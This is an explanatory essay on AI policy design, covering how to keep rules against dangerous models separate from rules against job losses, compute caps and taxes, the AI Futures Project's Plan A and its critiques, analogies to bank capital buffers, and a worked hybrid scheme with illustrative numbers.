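Even among rules that slow development, the effect depends on what they limit. According to felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, final training runs use only about 10% of the computing power that companies spend on research and development. A limit on training runs would therefore leave most experiments untouched. A moratorium on data centres is too broad, because it restricts research, training and everyday use alike, even for specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sanders's bill, described in section 4, relies mainly on such a moratorium to address unsafe products, job losses, electricity bills and environmental damage.

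### Tinbergen's principle

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in the 1950s that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. Here the two targets are less danger from new models and fewer job losses. The instruments are a development slowdown of strength x and a rollout slowdown of strength y. Suppose that

reduction in danger = 4x + y

reduction in job losses = x + 3y.

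A government that wants to reduce danger by 9 units and job losses by 5 can choose x = 2 and y = 1. If it only slowed development, it would need x = 5 to save enough jobs. That would reduce danger by 20 units, more than twice the target, and delay many harmless models.

Each instrument can affect both targets, as long as the two do so in different proportions. A tax on AI chips and a halt to new data centres both make computing power scarcer, so having both would be little better than having one.

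Central banks face a similar choice, because they want both stable prices and a stable financial system. In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Nuguer (2018) compared two designs in a model of the economy. The first used a single interest-rate rule that also responded to credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. The second left spreads out of the interest-rate rule and added another rule that subsidised lenders when spreads rose. The two separate rules produced smoother business cycles and left people better off. This result comes only from a model of a different problem, but it illustrates why adding unemployment to a rule for dangerous AI models could make that rule worse.

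Separate rules may also need separate committees. Ben Broadbent of the Bank of England argued in *Monetary and Macroprudential* that a merged committee might pay too much attention to the goals it can verify most easily, such as stable inflation, and too little to financial stability. An AI regulator responsible for both jobs and safety could similarly neglect safety, because it would see unemployment figures every month but could not observe an epidemic it had prevented.

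In June, Amodei released one plan for testing models and a separate one for job displacement. Both would slow only rollout, and the speed limit he proposed in November would help fill that gap.

### Does slowing sales also slow research?

One objection to separate actions is that sales of existing models help pay for the next ones, so slowing rollout also slows development. Sales do help fund development, and the Windfall Trust cites an estimate that Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold in roughly the first half of 2026. But investors also pay for research, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May.

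Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on research, $25 billion of it from sales and the rest from investors. If a rollout limit reduced sales income by 10%, the research budget would shrink by $2.5 billion, or about 6%. If investors then expected lower profits and cut their contribution by a third, the budget would shrink by about 19% in total. This side effect would be noticeable but much too unpredictable for a government to rely on when a model is dangerous.

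A development slowdown could also make job losses worse. A company might use 60% of its chips for research and 40% to serve customers. If a cap cut the research share to 40%, the company could use the freed chips to serve 50% more customers, probably at lower prices, and employers could automate faster.

In the equations above, this would change the effect of x on job losses from +1 to −1. The government could still reach both targets with a development slowdown of 1.7 and a rollout slowdown of 2.2, though the rollout slowdown would have to be more than twice as strong as before. Similarly, in the model in *Targeting Financial Stability*, central banks usually loosen monetary policy when regulators make banks hold more capital.

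### Taxes, caps and critical windows

felipecalerof proposes a hybrid scheme with separate actions for different harms. It starts from the idea of a critical window, a range of ability just below the dangerous level, where preparation is most useful. Researchers can study models similar to the ones they worry about, and workers and politicians can see what is coming.

Suppose this window runs from models that can do 16 hours of expert work to models that can do 64. If ability doubles every four months, developers pass through the window in eight months. A six-month pause when models can do 8 hours of work would delay the window without lengthening it. The pause could also shorten the window, because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, and developers could use that stored progress, called an overhang, as soon as the pause ended. If ability then doubled every three months,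 the window would last six months. Slowing development to half speed throughout the window, with no pause beforehand, would extend it from eight months to 16.

The scheme has four main parts:

- a yearly cap on the computing power each company may use for research and development, which a company could raise with an approved safety case;
- a tax on that computing power, which rises as the company approaches the cap;
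- a cap on single training runs, so that a company cannot put its whole allowance into one enormous model;
- a separate tax on the use of AI, higher for more capable models, in case of mass unemployment.

felipecalerof prefers caps for catastrophes, where a small step could take a model past a dangerous point, and taxes for harms that increase gradually. Taxes also let the most valuable uses continue.

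The tax on use is the weakest part. It is based on the assumption that more capable models replace workers while less capable ones mostly assist them. felipecalerof accepts that this may be wrong, and would switch to a flat tax if job losses turned out to depend on the amount of AI use, or drop the tax if there were no job losses. Open-weight models limit how high the tax can go, because firms can run them on their own computers. AI's low price is another problem. If a job pays $50,000 a year and AI can do it for $5,000, even a 100% tax would leave AI at a fifth of the worker's salary.

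The proposal meets the first condition for coherence better than most, but it does not specify the thresholds. It suggests automatic circuit-breakers, or a schedule of limits that applies unless officials override it. Someone would still have to judge when society had prepared enough to end the slowdown.

### Plan A: a limit that is always on

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would limit AI continuously, which avoids the question of when a trigger should fire. The group released the plan in July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*.

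Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies could keep training models below a capability limit, which the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the limit at the level of the best human experts and use models at that level to work on alignment. They would raise the limit further only once they were very confident that AI systems were aligned.

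Plan A deals with job losses mainly by compensating people. Rodriguez and Cox write that in the scenario only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone receives a citizens' dividend. Countries would also let robots and computing power grow at most fourfold a year and sell permits for them. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, suggests leaving the robot cap out of the main deal. It gives 2031 as the median forecast for a large labour shock, a year before the cap appears in the scenario. Democrats might also want a strict cap to protect jobs, and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. This is a good practical reason to separate the two kinds of rule, because a quarrel over robots could endanger an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe.

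In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson sets out the best-known technical objection, which is that computing power built up during a slowdown would make AI advance much faster if the slowdown collapsed. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks (5² = 25 times as fast). If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

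The plan calls for building American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if the other cheated. Davidson doubts that a government would destroy them, because it would lose its own data centres too, and eventually much of its economy. Davidson leans towards the reverse approach of freezing computing power and letting software improve slowly.

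*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, replies that governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms, which leak, and that extra computing power lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. But the post also cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. How fast AI would advance after a breakdown therefore matters a great deal, though the review argues that the danger may depend more on how well people understand alignment when the explosion begins than on how fast it goes.

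Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that Plan A concentrates power, writing that "a cadre of elites decides which research directions are permissible". Krier would rely on trial and error, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that private companies would still do the research, no world regulator would exist, and the public could inspect the evidence behind each ban. It adds that the US president can already block models through export controls.

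Publishing the evidence would make abuse easier to notice but would not remove the officials responsible. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes the plan for having no actual decision procedures. If so, nobody can yet tell how the two governments would settle a disagreement over the ceiling. A continuous limit avoids choosing one threshold, but somebody has to keep deciding how fast the limit should rise.

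### Two-part release conditions

It makes sense to require both scientific consensus and public buy-in before ending the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, because they are separate permissions for the same activity. A surgeon similarly needs both a sound medical reason to operate and the patient's consent. Requiring both means a longer wait. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met within five years, the chance of meeting both in that time would be 25%.

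When two slowdowns address separate harms, each needs its own condition for ending. Suppose a developer has made a dangerous model safe by March, but displaced workers take three more years to recover. If a combined slowdown ended only when both problems were solved, the developer would have to hold back a safe model for three years because of job losses that older models caused. If it ended when either problem was solved, a developer could release a dangerous model once the job market recovered.

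### A formula that informs but does not bind

Bank regulators have tried a compromise between automatic rules and free judgement. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, they wanted banks to build up extra capital, which absorbs losses, when lending grew unusually fast. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is private credit as a percentage of GDP minus its long-term trend. The suggested buffer, as a percentage of a bank's assets weighted by risk, is

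buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2),

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 2.5%. A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. National authorities have to calculate this figure and take it into account, but they set the actual buffer themselves.

In practice, authorities paid the formula little attention. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that it did not explain the buffers that European authorities set between 2014 and 2023. The most important factor was whether a country chose to keep a small buffer even in normal times. If authorities had followed the formula before the financial crisis, banks would have had about €289 billion of extra capital, more than the €240 billion that governments later spent on supporting them. This comparison somewhat overstates the formula's benefit, because spare capital in one country would not necessarily have saved a bank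 in another. The formula gave poor guidance before the pandemic, when many countries had a negative gap and so a suggested buffer of zero.

A formula for AI could fail in either way. Sarma and colleagues' warning against trip wires is a reason not to make it fully automatic, but officials may ignore a formula that is only advice. A better arrangement would apply the formula by default and let officials depart from it if they publish their reasons.

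The timing would have to differ from that of the banking rules, which give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer and let reductions take effect immediately. A slowdown over a dangerous model should start at once and end gradually, so that delayed progress does not arrive all at once. A limit on job cuts should also start without a year's notice, because firms would otherwise rush to dismiss people before it began. The sectoral version of the buffer, described by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is a more useful model. It covers lending to a single sector, such as home loans, and a rule about jobs could likewise cover only the occupations in trouble.

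### A worked hybrid scheme

The scheme below combines these ideas. Its numbers are illustrations, and a real legislature would need to test them.

| | Danger rule | Jobs rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Outside tests of each frontier model and its safeguards | The earnings gap between workers exposed to AI and other workers |
| Threshold | Testers cannot rule out that the model could help cause mass deaths, and its safeguards are inadequate | A gap of 2 percentage points |
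| Who decides | A safety regulator, with appeal to a court | The labour department, which applies a formula unless it publishes reasons not to |
| Slowing action | The developer stops training, using and releasing the model, and may not move its chips to other research | Large employers may cut only a set share of jobs in exposed occupations each year |
| Release condition | Testers confirm that the safeguards are adequate, and the chips then return to research over five months | The gap falls below 2 points, or the legislature ends the limit |

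To calculate the earnings gap, a statistical agency would take everyone who worked in an exposed occupation on a fixed date and follow their average earnings, counting people without work as earning nothing. It would do the same for all other workers. If average earnings rose by 1% in the exposed group and 9% in the other, the gap would be 8 percentage points. Unlike the unemployment rate, this measure captures the lost earnings of people who have taken worse-paid jobs or stopped looking for work. It leaves out graduates who never found a first job, so the agency would have to track them separately.

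For gaps between 2 and 10 points, the share of exposed jobs that a large employer may cut each year is

allowed cuts = 30% − 2.5% × (gap − 2).

The share stays at 10% for larger gaps. The agency would measure cuts against the firm's staff numbers a year before the limit began, so firms would gain nothing by rushing to cut jobs before then. It could check the cuts in payroll records and would not need to establish whether AI caused them. The rule limits only job cuts, so a hospital could still use a new model to diagnose patients, and a software company could use one to repair security flaws. Its main weakness is that a new competitor with no staff to cut could take customers from established firms. Firms that lost sales to such competitors would need an exemption from the limit.

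**Danger without job loss.** Testers find that a new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and that simple tricks get past its safeguards. Unemployment is low and the earnings gap is 1 point. The danger rule stops the model, while the jobs rule stays inactive and firms keep using the models they already have. If the developer has 60,000 research chips and the model was using 15,000, other research continues on the remaining 45,000. Once testers approve the safeguards, the developer can return 3,000 chips a month to research. In the meantime, it may use the idle chips to serve customers. If that speeds up job losses, the earnings gap will widen, which can trigger the jobs rule.

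Suppose models already on sale are replacing clerks and call-centre staff, but no new model fails its safety tests. The earnings gap reaches 8 points, so large employers can cut at most 15% of their exposed jobs a year. A bank that wanted to cut 800 of its 1,000 call-centre workers within a year can cut only 150 annually, so the cuts take more than five years. Training of new models continues, though developers may have somewhat less money for it because their customers save less by buying AI.

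Both triggers apply if a model that could automate most AI research fails its safety tests while the earnings gap is 12 points. The developer has to stop work on the model, and the bank may cut only 100 jobs a year. If testers approve the safeguards six months later, the developer can release the model even though workers have not recovered. Employers can buy it, but the limit on job cuts still applies, so the release does not cause a sudden wave of layoffs. If workers recover first, the limit on job cuts ends and the model stays on hold.

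The jobs rule compares exposed workers with the rest, so it would not work if the released model could do nearly every job. As a backup, the law could require the legislature to choose between a new limit and income support whenever unemployment reached 10% or average earnings across all workers fell by 5%.
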